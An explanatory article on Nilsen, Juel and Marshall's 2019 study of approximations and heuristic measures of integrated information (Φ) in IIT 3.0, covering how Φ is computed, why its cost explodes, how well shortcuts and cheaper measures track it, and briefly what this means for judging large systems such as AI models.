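# Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) on approximating integrated information (Φ)

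## What is Φ, and why can it be calculated only for very small systems?

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested whether faster calculations can substitute for calculating Φ ("phi"), the quantity that integrated information theory (IIT) equates with a system's degree of consciousness. In simulated networks of three to six elements, shortcuts that keep most of the original calculation came very close to the true value but saved little computation. Faster measures based on other ideas tracked only a network's peak Φ, its highest value across all states, and identified low-Φ networks better than high-Φ ones.

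IIT is a mathematical theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times. Most research on consciousness looks for the brain activity that accompanies experience. Tononi and his colleagues instead start from features that they take every experience to have, and derive from them what a physical system must be like to have experiences. One such feature is unity, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) illustrate in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* with the word "SONO" on a blank page. Seeing the word is not the same as seeing "SO" on one half-page plus "NO" on another. The physical counterpart of this unity is a system that does something as a whole that its parts do not do separately.

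Φ measures how much a system in a given state specifies about its own past and future beyond what its parts specify. IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a system, and that Φ is the amount of experience. The theory is contested, but whether Φ can be computed does not depend on whether the theory is true. Nilsen and colleagues used version 3.0, which Oizumi and colleagues published in 2014, and Φ here means the Φ of that version unless another is named. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which Juel and Marshall co-authored, has since replaced it.

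### Two nodes and a cut

In a simple example, two nodes, A and B, are each either on or off, and each copies the other's state at every time step. If A is on now, B will be on next. In IIT, cutting the connection from A to B means replacing A's signal with random noise, so B is equally likely to be on or off next, whatever A's present state. The cut loses one bit, which is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses one bit. Because every cut loses information, the pair's Φ is above zero.

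Suppose instead that A drives B and nothing returns. Cutting the connection from A to B still loses a bit of information, but cutting from B to A loses nothing, since there was no signal to replace. Φ measures the loss only for the cut that loses the least, called the minimum information partition, so this pair has a Φ of 0 even though A affects B. Oizumi and colleagues defend this rule with the example of a company's executive board. An employee who transcribes the recording of a board meeting but cannot send anything back depends on the board without being an integral part of it. By the same reasoning, any network in which signals run only forward has a Φ of 0, however large it is.

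Measuring the loss in bits is a simplification. IIT 3.0 uses the earth mover's distance, which treats two probability distributions as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one into the other. Work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, and the distance between two states is the number of nodes that differ between them. Changing "B is certainly on" to an even chance of being on or off moves half of the probability by one node, so the earth mover's distance is 0.5. Moving half of the probability from "both nodes on" to "both nodes off" gives 1, because two nodes differ. Oizumi and colleagues wanted a difference in two elements to count for more than a difference in one.

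### The calculation in order

Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) describe PyPhi, a free Python package that is the reference software for IIT. Nilsen and colleagues also used it. Its input is the transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of moving from each state of a system to each possible next state. A network of n on-off nodes has 2^n states, so the table has 2^n rows and 2^n columns, or 2^(2n) entries. That makes 16 entries for the copying pair and 4,096 for six nodes. Because PyPhi requires that the nodes influence one another only from one step to the next, it can use a smaller table with 2^n × n entries. This saves a lot of memory, but the number of rows still doubles with every added node.

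The program then picks a subset of the network as a candidate system and holds all nodes outside it in their present states. Inside the candidate system, it tests every possible mechanism, meaning any group of one or more nodes that might jointly constrain what happens in the system. It pairs each mechanism with every possible purview, the group of nodes whose past or future the mechanism might constrain. Six nodes form 63 groups, which gives 63 × 63 = 3,969 pairs to evaluate for the past and again for the future.

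For each pair of mechanism and purview, the calculation produces a cause-effect repertoire, which consists of one probability distribution over the purview's previous states and one over its next states, given the mechanism's present state. To find the distribution over next states, it holds the mechanism fixed and feeds in noise from the other nodes. To find the distribution over previous states, it first treats them all as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule. How much a mechanism constrains the past can depend heavily on its state. For example, an AND gate with three inputs turns on only if all three were on, so only one of the eight possible input states could have come before if the gate is on, compared with seven if it is off.

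A group of nodes counts as a mechanism only if it does more than its members do separately. To test this, PyPhi divides the mechanism and purview into two parts, replaces the connections between the parts with noise and measures how far the repertoire shifts. The smallest shift over all divisions is the mechanism's own integrated information, written with a lowercase φ. A six-node mechanism with a six-node purview allows 2,047 divisions. Computing the size of each shift, the distance between two repertoires, is also slow. For a purview of n nodes, the general method takes time proportional to n × 2^(3n), so one more node multiplies the time by more than eight. For repertoires over future states, PyPhi can use a theorem that breaks the distance into a sum over single nodes, which takes almost no time to compute, but repertoires over past states still need the general method.

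The program selects the purview with the highest φ for the past and the one with the highest φ for the future, then assigns the mechanism the lower of the two values. If that value is above zero, the mechanism and its selected cause and effect form a concept. The copying pair has two concepts, each with a φ of 0.5, because A constrains the past and future of B, and B constrains those of A. A and B taken jointly do not form another concept.

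To calculate Φ, the program then cuts the connections from one part of the candidate system to the other, in one direction only. It rebuilds the whole set of concepts from the altered table and measures how much the set has changed, using an extended earth mover's distance that weights each concept by its φ. In the copying pair, a cut from A to B destroys both concepts, because A loses its effect and B loses its cause. Each concept has a φ of 0.5 and lay at a distance of 1 from no constraint (0.5 for the past and 0.5 for the future), so Φ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Oizumi and colleagues report the same value for a light detector made of two elements that feed back on each other, which they call a "minimally conscious" photodiode. Their main worked example has three nodes, an OR, an AND and an XOR gate. Six of its seven possible mechanisms form concepts, the cut that changes the set of concepts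 least destroys four of the six, and Φ is 1.92.

A system of n nodes has 2^n − 2 one-way cuts, so a system of six nodes has 62. For each cut, the program repeats its search through mechanisms, purviews and divisions, because a cut can create concepts that the intact system lacked.

The remaining step is to find the major complex, the subset of the network with the highest Φ, which is the conscious part according to IIT 3.0. A six-node network has 57 subsets of two or more nodes, and each needs its own analysis. The whole network does not always have the highest Φ. Oizumi and colleagues describe a connected network of three COPY gates and three AND gates in which each of the three two-gate modules has a higher Φ than the whole. Under IIT, this network is three small conscious systems rather than one larger one. The Φ value found this way applies to only one state of the network, so finding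 peak Φ means repeating the calculation for every state the network can reach.

### How the cost grows

The numbers of states, subsets, mechanisms, purviews and divisions all grow exponentially, and these numbers are multiplied together. Mayner and colleagues put the running time for a binary system of n nodes on the order of n × 53^n. Going from six nodes to seven therefore multiplies the running time by about 62 (53 × 7/6), and going from six to ten multiplies it by about 13 million.

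| Nodes | States | Entries in the full matrix | Mechanism–purview pairs, each for past and future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 49 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 3,969 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 17 million | about 17 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion |

The growth law describes the worst case, and measured computing times have risen more slowly. PyPhi skips any candidate system in which some node has no path of connections to another, because its Φ must be 0, and it rules out many purviews on similar grounds. A sparse network can therefore take far less computing time than a dense one of the same size. Without these shortcuts, nobody could analyse ten nodes. Even with them, Mayner and colleagues set the practical limit at about 10 to 12 nodes. Nilsen and colleagues gave the same figure in 2019, adding that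 work on systems of 20 to 30 elements depended on special assumptions about the system.

Newer software does not appear to have raised this limit. PyPhi's project page still lists the 1.x line, which implements IIT 3.0, as the current release. In Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyphi*, the latest entry is version 1.2.0, whose notes list fixes and renamed functions but no faster algorithm. Version 2.0, for IIT 4.0, is in development and includes formulas that give an upper bound on Φ without the full calculation. An upper bound could show that a system's Φ is low, but not that it is high.

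IIT 4.0 does not reduce the computation, because it has more kinds of cuts than IIT 3.0. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives 150 directed cuts for a system of four units and 1,061 for five, compared with 14 and 30 in IIT 3.0. In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) used PyPhi to compare Φ in waking and sleeping rodents. The systems had four elements, and Onoda notes that earlier studies typically used four or five. At the worst-case rate, a computer a thousand times faster would raise a limit of ten nodes to only eleven.

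There are exceptions for systems with a special structure. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved a lower bound on the Φ of IIT 4.0 for certain ring networks of eight or more nodes, in which each node combines its own state with those of two neighbours by an exclusive-or rule. The bound exceeds 26 million at twenty nodes, and the proof assistant Lean has checked every step of the proof. Because the ring is regular, a proof can replace the enumeration. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes an IIT analysis of a 117-unit computer with a comparatively feed-forward design. Neither result offers a method for calculating Φ in an arbitrary network of that size.

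### Knowing every transition

Even with unlimited computing time, researchers could not calculate Φ for most real systems, because they would first need the system's complete transition probability matrix. The prescribed way to obtain it is to put the system into each of its possible states and observe what it does next, repeating this many times if its behaviour is partly random. At one state per second, a single pass through the states of a 20-element system takes 12 days. For 30 elements it takes 34 years. The difficulty is more basic for a brain, because no experimenter can set all of its neurons to a chosen state. Oizumi and colleagues accept that this exhaustive procedure is unfeasible for brains.

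The usual substitute is to observe the system and count its transitions between states. Onoda pooled the neurons recorded in the visual cortex of mice, 78 per animal on average, into four groups, one for each of four cortical layers or sublayers. A group counted as on if any of its neurons fired within a short time window. Four groups have 16 states, few enough to estimate a 16 × 16 table from a recording of a few hours. But the table describes the groups rather than the individual neurons, and Φ varied with the length of the window, peaking at around 50 milliseconds.

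A recording also shows only the states that a system happens to enter, and two elements may change together because something outside the recording drives both. The method assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and that, given the present state, the elements change independently of one another. Mayner and colleagues warn that tables estimated from recordings such as EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, may violate these assumptions. If either assumption fails, PyPhi may still return a number, but it might not be the system's Φ.

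This obstacle disappears in a simulated network. Nilsen and colleagues wrote the rule for every node, so they could derive each matrix exactly, with every state leading to only one next state. Computing time was the only remaining limit, and networks of at most six nodes were well within it. They could therefore test the measures that are faster to compute against exact values of Φ.

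## Do shortcuts in the calculation give the right Φ, and how much time do they save?

Nilsen and colleagues tested five shortcuts, or approximations. Two of them, cut-one and no-new-concepts, gave almost exactly the right Φ in networks of three to six nodes. Cut-one was also about eleven times as fast as the exact calculation at six nodes. But computing time grows so steeply with network size that this speed-up only allows researchers to analyze networks about one node larger in the same time.

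### The test networks

The sample consists of 2,032 random networks: 131 with three nodes, 675 with four, 866 with five and 360 with six. Each node is on or off, and each connection either excites or inhibits the node it leads to. A node is on at the next step if more of its excitatory inputs than its inhibitory inputs are on now, and off otherwise. No node connects to itself, and the networks have no outside input or noise. Nilsen and colleagues varied the chance of a connection from one node to another from 20% to 100%, and the chance that a connection was inhibitory from zero to 80%. They checked that no network was a relabelled copy of another.

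This sample covers the smallest networks almost completely and the larger ones hardly at all. Three nodes have six possible connections, each excitatory, inhibitory or absent. That allows 138 different networks, not counting relabelled copies, and the sample includes 131 of them. By the same count there are 22,815 possible networks of four nodes, about 29 million of five and nearly 300 billion of six. A computer crash destroyed some results for 51 six-node networks, so several comparisons cover 1,981 networks rather than 2,032.

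The rule for the nodes also limits the sample. A node with only excitatory inputs works as an OR gate, and no choice of connections produces a two-input AND gate or an XOR gate. The sample therefore could not include the three-gate network that Oizumi and colleagues used as their main worked example.

Most of the networks had little integration. Φ averaged 0.015 in the three-node networks and 0.386 in the six-node ones, and most networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1. Those with a peak of 0 included networks in which signals run only forward. In those with a peak of 1, the major complex was typically a simple one-way ring. The share of networks with a peak above 1 grew with network size.

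### Why the study also used peak Φ

Φ describes one state of a network, but most of the measures in the study that take less computation give a single value for the whole network. Nilsen and colleagues therefore also recorded each network's highest Φ to compare with these values.

The neuroscientist Nao Tsuchiya, who helped develop one of those measures that take less computation, questioned this choice in a signed review of the paper. He described a network whose Φ is very low in most states and very high in just one. The network counts as highly conscious by its peak Φ but hardly conscious by its mean Φ. Tsuchiya thought a mean that counts every state equally was a possible alternative. He rejected a mean that weights states by how often the network visits them, because an outside observer would have to count the visits, whereas IIT defines consciousness from the system's own perspective.

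Nilsen and colleagues replied that peak Φ represents a network's capacity for consciousness, not its present level. In their data, peak Φ had a correlation of about 0.92 with the equally weighted mean, which suggested that a network with a high peak usually had several states with high Φ. Repeating the analysis with the mean instead of the peak barely changed the results, and Tsuchiya himself had written that the high correlation made this a minor issue in practice.

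That answer is good enough for small random networks, but it does not rule out a lone peak in a network designed or evolved for a particular task. Networks without noise, if left alone, also settle into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, and they may pass through their highest-Φ state once and never return to it. Nilsen and colleagues acknowledged that peak Φ would probably be less closely related to an average over time. Since IIT ties consciousness to a system's present state, a high peak Φ cannot show that the system is conscious now.

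### What each shortcut skips

The study reports Pearson correlations for the approximations, which equal 1 when two sets of values lie exactly on a rising straight line. A correlation can be high even if the approximate values are all too high or all too low, so the lines that Nilsen and colleagues fitted to the data also matter.

Cut-one limits the search for the minimum information partition to cuts that separate a single node from the rest. (The paper's overview of measures refers to cutting one "connection", but the text makes clear that the shortcut isolates a node.) Only 12 of the 62 one-way cuts of a six-node system do this. The smallest loss among those 12 cannot be below the smallest loss among all 62, so cut-one can overestimate Φ but never underestimate it. The overestimate was small, about 2% for single states and 4% for peak Φ according to the fitted lines, and the correlation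 with the exact value was 0.999 for both.

But small networks are an easy test for this shortcut. In a three-node system every cut isolates one node, so cut-one is exact. It tries 8 of the 14 cuts at four nodes and 12 of the 62 at six, but at ten nodes it would try only 20 of 1,022. It seems most likely to fail in a network of two dense groups with few links between them, where the cut that loses the least information may well run between the groups. Six-node networks have little room for this structure, and the results give little evidence of how often cut-one would fail in such networks.

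The no-new-concepts shortcut saves work by rechecking only the existing concepts after each cut, rather than searching every possible mechanism again for concepts the cut may have created. Its results also had a correlation of 0.999 with the true values, both for single states and for the peak, and its fitted line was practically identical to the true values. New concepts evidently made almost no difference to Φ in these networks.

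The whole-system shortcut skips the search for the major complex and calculates Φ for the entire network. The entire network is one of the candidates for the major complex, so its Φ cannot exceed the true value. Suppose a third node joins the copying pair, copies A and sends nothing back. The pair still has a Φ of 1, but all three nodes together have a Φ of 0. Whole-system values correlated with Φ at 0.936 for single states and 0.977 for the peak. On the fitted line, a network with a true peak of 2 gets a value of about 1.7.

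Iterative-cut avoids the mistake in the three-node example. It removes any node that has no inputs or no outputs, and any node that the network can never turn on or never turn off, such as one with only inhibitory inputs. It then repeats the check, because removing one node can leave another without inputs or outputs. IIT 3.0 excludes all such nodes from the major complex, so the approximation is to assume that all the remaining nodes belong to it. The correlations were 0.955 for single states and 0.987 for the peak. Iterative-cut values are never too high, since they are the Φ of one subset.

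Tsuchiya thought the rule about unreachable states was inconsistent. The researchers dropped a node because the network could never turn it on, yet they built their description of the network by putting it into states it could never reach by itself. Nilsen and colleagues answered that an experimenter can always set a node to either state. Their rule identifies nodes whose state the network cannot change internally, and those nodes can be cut off without loss under IIT 3.0.

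The fifth shortcut, which applies only to peak Φ, is to calculate Φ for a few randomly chosen states instead of all of them. The correlation between the estimated and true peaks was 0.688 with one state, 0.859 with five and 0.893 with fifteen. The raw estimates from five states were also far too low. On the fitted line, a network with a true peak of 2 gets an estimate of about 0.6, which is close to the mean Φ of such a network. Sampling a few states can therefore help to rank networks, but the values need rescaling before they can be used as estimates of peak Φ.

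Most of the networks had a peak of 0 or 1, so a shortcut could have scored well just by telling those two groups apart. Nilsen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without those networks in the April 2019 preprint. The correlation fell by 0.004 for cut-one, stayed the same for no-new-concepts, and rose slightly for whole-system and iterative-cut. The only noticeable drop was 0.08, for the estimate from five states.

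In the preprint, Nilsen and colleagues also tested the definition itself by comparing IIT 3.0, which considers only divisions into two parts, with a version that allows more. The two versions had correlations above 0.95, but single-state Φ was on average 32% higher when more parts were allowed. Φ could rise because PyPhi defines a division slightly differently in this mode, so the new set of divisions does not contain all of the old ones. If it did, the extra options could only have lowered the minimum. The choice of rules for cutting a system thus changed the size of Φ much more than cut-one or no-new-concepts did.

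### How much time they save

In their preprint, Nilsen and colleagues measured how long it took to find peak Φ, averaging over seven densely connected networks of each size. The exact calculation took 0.4 seconds at three nodes, 1.5 seconds at four, 103 seconds at five and 9,397 seconds, or more than two and a half hours, at six. They ran it on a 16-core machine, dividing the states among the cores. They call the times "guiding at best" because they depend on the hardware and each program's efficiency.

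| Calculation | Correlation with Φ, single states | Correlation with peak Φ | Seconds at six nodes | Growth in time per added node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | – | 9,397 | 31-fold |
| Whole-system | 0.936 | 0.977 | 8,380 | 32-fold |
| Iterative-cut | 0.955 | 0.987 | 8,176 | 32-fold |
| No-new-concepts | 0.999 | 0.999 | 7,070 | 29-fold |
| Cut-one | 0.999 | 0.999 | 875 | 14-fold |

The whole-system shortcut analyses one candidate system instead of 57 but saved only 11% of the time, because the largest candidate accounts for nearly all of the computation. A six-node network took about 90 times as long to analyse as a five-node one. Iterative-cut saves more only if it can remove nodes, and a dense network has few to remove. The no-new-concepts shortcut saved a quarter of the time.

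Cut-one saved 91% of the computing time, but this lets researchers analyse only about one more node in the same time. Going from six nodes to seven multiplies cut-one's time by about 14, from 875 seconds to roughly 12,000, which is somewhat more than the exact calculation needs for six nodes. The advantage grows slowly with network size. If both growth rates held, cut-one could handle about twelve nodes in the time that the exact calculation needs for ten.

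The growth rates are probably too low, because they come from a curve fitted to all four sizes and the smallest networks pull them down. Going from three nodes to four added only about a second, but going from five to six multiplied the time by 92 for the exact calculation and by 33 for cut-one. At these steeper rates, the time cut-one saves at six nodes would be enough to add a little less than one node.

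Sampling five of the 64 states of a six-node network should take about 8% of the time needed for all 64, a saving close to that from cut-one. But the result is less accurate, and sampling doesn't help a researcher who wants the Φ of one particular state, since each sampled state still needs the full calculation.

Cut-one leaves much of the computation in place because it shortens only the search over cuts of the whole candidate system. For every cut that remains, the program still pairs each mechanism with each purview and tries every way of dividing the pair. Nilsen and colleagues suggest extending the same idea to those divisions. This could save more time because the program has to find a minimum partition for every pair, but only one for the candidate system as a whole. They also suggest looking for the smallest subset of nodes that still gives a good estimate of Φ. This would work less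 well for highly integrated networks, where the major complex is more likely to be the entire network.

All five shortcuts also need the complete transition probability matrix, so even a much faster version of cut-one would not give the Φ of a brain.

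## How well do cheaper measures built on other principles track Φ?

Several faster measures correlate fairly well with peak Φ across a large set of networks, but none predicts the Φ of a single state well. Nilsen and colleagues tested nine of these heuristic measures, which are based on ideas behind Φ but don't follow the IIT 3.0 calculation. The best had rank correlations with peak Φ of just over 0.8, and most took less than a second for a six-node network, while the exact calculation took more than two and a half hours. On most of the measures, networks with low scores had low peak Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in peak Φ.

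### Measures that need the full transition probability matrix

Four of the measures use the same transition probability matrix as Φ. One is the Φ of IIT 2.0, which Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) defined in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* as the information a system generates by entering its present state, beyond what its parts generate independently. In the copying pair, the present state of both nodes determines their previous state, which is two bits of information. A's present state alone gives no information about A's past, and the same is true of B, so the pair has a Φ of two bits under IIT 2.0. The calculation covers only the past and treats the system as one unit, without searching through mechanisms and purviews.

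The second measure is a hybrid of IIT 2.0 and 3.0 that considers effects as well as causes. Nilsen and colleagues credit it to Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016). They included both versions partly because other researchers had derived time-series measures from IIT 2.0, and those measures would be less likely to track Φ if IIT 2.0 disagreed with IIT 3.0.

The other two measures, D1 and D2, come from *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* (Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi, 2016). D1 is the number of states the network can enter from at least one state. D2 measures how much those states differ. It is the sum of u × (1 − u) over all nodes, where u is the probability that a node will be on at the next step when its inputs are random. A node that is equally likely to be on or off contributes 0.25, the maximum. An OR gate with two inputs is on three times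 out of four, so it contributes about 0.19. A node that never changes contributes nothing.

Marshall and colleagues explain why a network with few reachable states tends to have a low Φ. A state that nothing leads to has no cause, so it has no concepts and a Φ of 0. In a network without noise, each unreachable state also gives some other state an extra possible predecessor, so that other state provides less information about the past. D2 matters for effects because a mechanism can do little to constrain a node that is nearly always on anyway. They used these relationships to prove that D1 and D2 set an upper limit on a network's average Φ, but not a lower one, since a system of pure noise can reach every state and still have a Φ of 0.

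### Measures computed from a time series

The remaining five measures need only a record of a system's activity, so researchers can apply them to brain recordings. Coalition entropy measures how evenly the system divides its time among its states. It is 0 for a system that stays in one state and 2 bits for one that spends equal time in each of four states. Lempel-Ziv complexity comes from data compression and reflects the number of distinct patterns in a series, so a repetitive series has a low value. It cannot distinguish complex, organized activity from random noise.

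The other three divide the system into two parts and measure what the division loses. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, describe Φ* as the information lost when one infers the system's past from its present using a model that ignores the links between the parts. Stochastic interaction is the increase in uncertainty about the past when one considers each part separately. Mediano and colleagues show that it also includes any correlation between the parts at a single moment, so two parts that merely change together can raise it. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other.

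Networks without noise soon settle into a repeating cycle, so a single run would show only a few of their states. Nilsen and colleagues therefore started each network from every possible state and joined the runs into one long series. For a network of n nodes, each run lasted at least 2^n + 1 steps, enough to complete the longest possible cycle. For six nodes, this meant 64 runs of 65 steps, or 24,960 on-off values.

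Lempel-Ziv complexity depends heavily on the length of a series, and the other time-series measures also varied with length. Nilsen and colleagues therefore ran smaller networks for longer, so that every series had about the same number of values. A three-node network ran for 1,040 steps from each of its eight states, but it must start repeating itself within eight steps, so most of its series was repetition. The series also included the jump at each restart, which the network's own dynamics did not produce.

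Nilsen and colleagues liken the restarts to transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which researchers disturb a brain with a magnetic pulse and record its response. But Nilsen's team restarted each network from every state, so the data for the time-series measures were much more complete than they would be for a brain.

### Agreement with Φ

Nilsen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation for these measures because they had no reason to expect the values to increase linearly with Φ. The correlation is 1 if a measure ranks all the networks in the same order as Φ. The third column of the table shows the correlation after networks with a peak Φ of 0 or 1 were removed. The single-state results, the changes made for the third column and the computing times come from the preprint.

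| Measure | Correlation with peak Φ | Without networks at 0 or 1 | Correlation with single-state Φ | Seconds at six nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ of IIT 2.0 | 0.838 | 0.549 | 0.622 | 692 |
| 2.0/3.0 hybrid | 0.832 | 0.566 | 0.473 | 850 |
| D1 (reachable states) | 0.827 | 0.703 | – | 0.0001 |
| Φ* | 0.816 | 0.698 | −0.076 | 0.6 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.722 | 0.616 | 0.411 | 0.02 |
| D2 (variance of the nodes) | 0.718 | 0.546 | – | 0.002 |
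| Coalition entropy | 0.711 | 0.306 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.537 | 0.600 | 0.156 | 0.38 |
| Mutual information | 0.306 | 0.316 | 0.118 | 0.06 |

The two measures that correlate best with Φ are poor substitutes for it. The hybrid takes nearly as long as the far more accurate cut-one shortcut, and IIT 2.0 is only slightly faster. D1 correlates almost as well and takes a tiny fraction of the time, but it still requires the full transition probability matrix.

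Φ* is the most promising of the measures that need only a time series. Its computing time grew by a factor of about 1.4 with each added node, but that rate would probably rise in larger networks. The program tried every way of dividing the network into two parts, and the number of divisions roughly doubles with each node, from 31 at six nodes to more than 500 million at thirty. Larger systems need a faster search. Mediano and colleagues describe a method that tests only a few likely divisions and can handle hundreds of nodes, though it may miss the division that loses the least information. The computing time for Lempel-Ziv complexity did not grow with network size, but the amount of data was the same for every network.

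For single states, only IIT 2.0 had a correlation with Φ above 0.5. D1 and D2 describe a whole network and have no value for one state. The time-series measures don't naturally have one either, so in the preprint Nilsen and colleagues calculated them from the run that followed each starting state. Tsuchiya objected in his review that most of each run comes after the starting state's effects have faded. Nilsen and colleagues agreed that nearly all the runs were long enough to settle into a cycle or fixed state, and they moved these results to an appendix. A shorter run might work better, but they had no principled way to choose its length.

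### How much the simplest networks contribute

Removing the networks with a peak Φ of 0 or 1 barely changed the correlations of the close approximations, but it lowered those of seven of the nine heuristic measures. The correlation fell to 0.703 for D1, 0.698 for Φ* and 0.616 for Lempel-Ziv complexity, and it fell by more than half for coalition entropy. IIT 2.0 dropped from first place to sixth.

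The published paper reports that the correlation fell for every heuristic measure, but the preprint's table shows small rises for mutual information and stochastic interaction. The rise brought stochastic interaction nearly level with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which suggests that stochastic interaction was worse at separating the simplest networks than at ranking the others.

The reduced sample is more relevant for judging whether a measure can identify highly integrated systems. A measure with a rank correlation of 0.7 with Φ accounts for about half of the variation in the order of the networks, so it can still rank an individual network far from its correct position.

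The single-state results depended even more on the simplest cases. When only states with a Φ above 1 were included, the correlation for IIT 2.0 fell from 0.622 to 0.226, and the correlations for the hybrid and Lempel-Ziv complexity were close to zero.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

A ring of three nodes illustrates the problem. A sends its state to B, B to C, and C back to A. Every state of the ring has exactly one predecessor, so all eight states are reachable and D1 is at its maximum for three nodes. Each node is on in half of the states, so D2 is also at its maximum, 0.75.

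But the ring's Φ is only 1. Each of its three nodes has a concept, because each constrains the past of one neighbour and the future of the other. Cutting the connection from A to B destroys A's concept, which loses its effect, and B's, which loses its cause, but leaves C's intact. Each destroyed concept contributes 0.5, as in the copying pair, so Φ is 1 in every state. Making the ring longer does not raise Φ. A six-node ring can reach all 64 of its states, but one cut still destroys only two concepts, so Φ is still 1.

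A high Φ thus requires many distinct states, but also integration, which D1 and D2 do not measure. This explains why networks with a low D1 had a low peak Φ, while the peak Φ of those with a high D1 varied widely. Nilsen and colleagues found the same pattern for D2, Lempel-Ziv complexity, Φ*, IIT 2.0 and the hybrid. They suggest using these measures as negative markers, because a low score is evidence that a network's peak Φ is low, but a high score is not good evidence that it is high. Coalition entropy, stochastic interaction and mutual information did not show this pattern, so even a low score on them is hard to interpret.

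Φ* seemed to rise steadily with peak Φ in most networks, but a separate cluster had a high Φ* and a low peak Φ. A high Φ* alone was therefore not enough to tell whether a network belonged to that cluster. Removing the most extreme values of Φ* changed the correlation only from 0.816 to 0.819, because most networks lay within a narrow band of low values.

This is why Nilsen and colleagues recommend the better measures for comparing groups of networks but not for assessing individual ones. In a comparison of two large groups, many of the errors cancel, so the group with the higher average score probably also has the higher average peak Φ. But errors don't cancel if they all go in the same direction. If one group is noisier, for example, its Lempel-Ziv complexity will be higher even if its Φ is not.

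### What the measures leave out

Part of the mismatch probably comes from how the measures cut a system. IIT 3.0 cuts connections in only one direction. IIT 2.0 and the hybrid cut them in both directions, and Φ*, stochastic interaction and mutual information separate the parts completely. If A drives B but B does not affect A, a cut in both directions breaks the connection from A to B, so IIT 2.0 gives the pair one bit of integrated information instead of none. Nilsen and colleagues think that these cruder cuts overestimate integration in feed-forward and ring-shaped networks, which may partly explain why high scores are so unreliable.

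The heuristic measures also leave out what IIT calls composition, the search for concepts in every group of nodes. They measure only the system as a whole, so two networks can have equally varied activity but very different sets of concepts. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that future measures could combine values from many subsets of nodes. However, the number of subsets doubles with every added node, so a measure that used all of them would lose much of its speed.

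Better measures of this kind might still not give the Φ of a particular state. A time series has to be long enough to estimate probabilities, and the system passes through many states during that time, so the result describes the system's typical behaviour rather than any one state.

### Comparison with earlier studies

Marshall and colleagues compared D1 and D2 with Φ in 2016, using 56 simulated agents with three or four internal nodes. They evolved the agents by random mutation, selecting those with high Φ. D1 and D2 had correlations of 0.668 and 0.452 with average Φ, compared with 0.827 and 0.718 with peak Φ in the 2019 study. Lempel-Ziv complexity and state entropy, which they measured while presenting the agents with varied stimuli, had correlations of 0.406 and 0.475.

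Nilsen, Juel and Marshall considered several possible reasons for the difference. Using average Φ instead of peak Φ barely changed their results. Applying the measures to whole networks rather than to the major complex did not seem to matter either. They concluded that the difference probably came from the type of network, since the evolved agents could use any logic gate, while the nodes in their own networks all followed one threshold rule.

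Another likely reason, suggested by the preprint, is that the 2016 agents had evolved to be integrated, whereas the 2019 sample included many networks with a peak Φ of 0. Without the networks whose peak Φ was 0 or 1, the 2019 correlation for D1 was 0.703, close to the earlier 0.668. Marshall and colleagues had also adjusted D1 and D2 for the number of nodes. The 2019 correlations combine networks of three to six nodes, and larger networks tend to have both more reachable states and a higher Φ. D1 may therefore track Φ less closely among networks of the same size than even the lower figure suggests.

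Mediano and colleagues compared six measures with one another rather than with Φ. They used networks of up to eight nodes with continuous values, where each node's next value was a weighted sum of the present values plus Gaussian noise. No two measures agreed throughout. Two of the six, Φ* and stochastic interaction, also appear in the 2019 study. In a network of two connected nodes, Φ* fell to zero as the noise reaching the nodes became more similar, while stochastic interaction grew without limit.

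Among six eight-node networks, a one-way ring had the highest value on four of the measures, including Φ*, and the second-highest on the other two. A ring of on-off nodes that copy one another has a Φ of only 1. The two rings are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that measures of this type can give high values to very simple structures.

Mediano and colleagues warned against treating their measures as approximations of the Φ in IIT 2.0 or 3.0. IIT starts from a hypothetical past in which every state was equally likely, while their measures use the states a system actually visits. Anil Seth, a co-author, repeated the caution in NeuroBanter's *Be careful what you measure*, but considered the focus on observable activity an advantage because it makes the measures usable on real data.

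An anonymous second reviewer of the 2019 paper found its analysis sound but doubted that it added enough to earlier work. Nilsen and colleagues replied that Mediano and colleagues had studied integrated information in general and had not compared any measure with the Φ of IIT 3.0, which is not defined for continuous values. Nilsen's group wanted to find out which measures could be used to test IIT. A measure that doesn't track Φ might still be useful for detecting consciousness in patients, but an experiment that uses a measure counts for or against IIT only to the extent that the measure tracks Φ. The reviewer accepted this answer.

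## What do the findings mean for judging large systems such as AI models?

Agreement with Φ in networks of three to six nodes does not show that a measure would track Φ in a brain or an AI model. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for systems that large, and some researchers argue that it has no definite value for any real physical system. Researchers can reach a few verdicts about large systems from their wiring or from a proof, without the full calculation. IIT applies to hardware, but the Φ-like scores researchers have calculated for language models describe the text the models produce.

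### Why agreement in small networks is not enough

Nilsen and colleagues argue that a measure must agree with Φ in small networks before anyone uses it to test IIT. Researchers have no reason to trust a measure in large networks if it fails in small ones, where they can check it. But a measure that succeeds in small networks may still fail in large ones, which can form structures that six nodes cannot. Mayeux points out that networks whose Φ grows at very different rates can look almost the same at the sizes that software can analyse. Mayeux's first guess about how fast Φ grows in exclusive-or rings was far too high.

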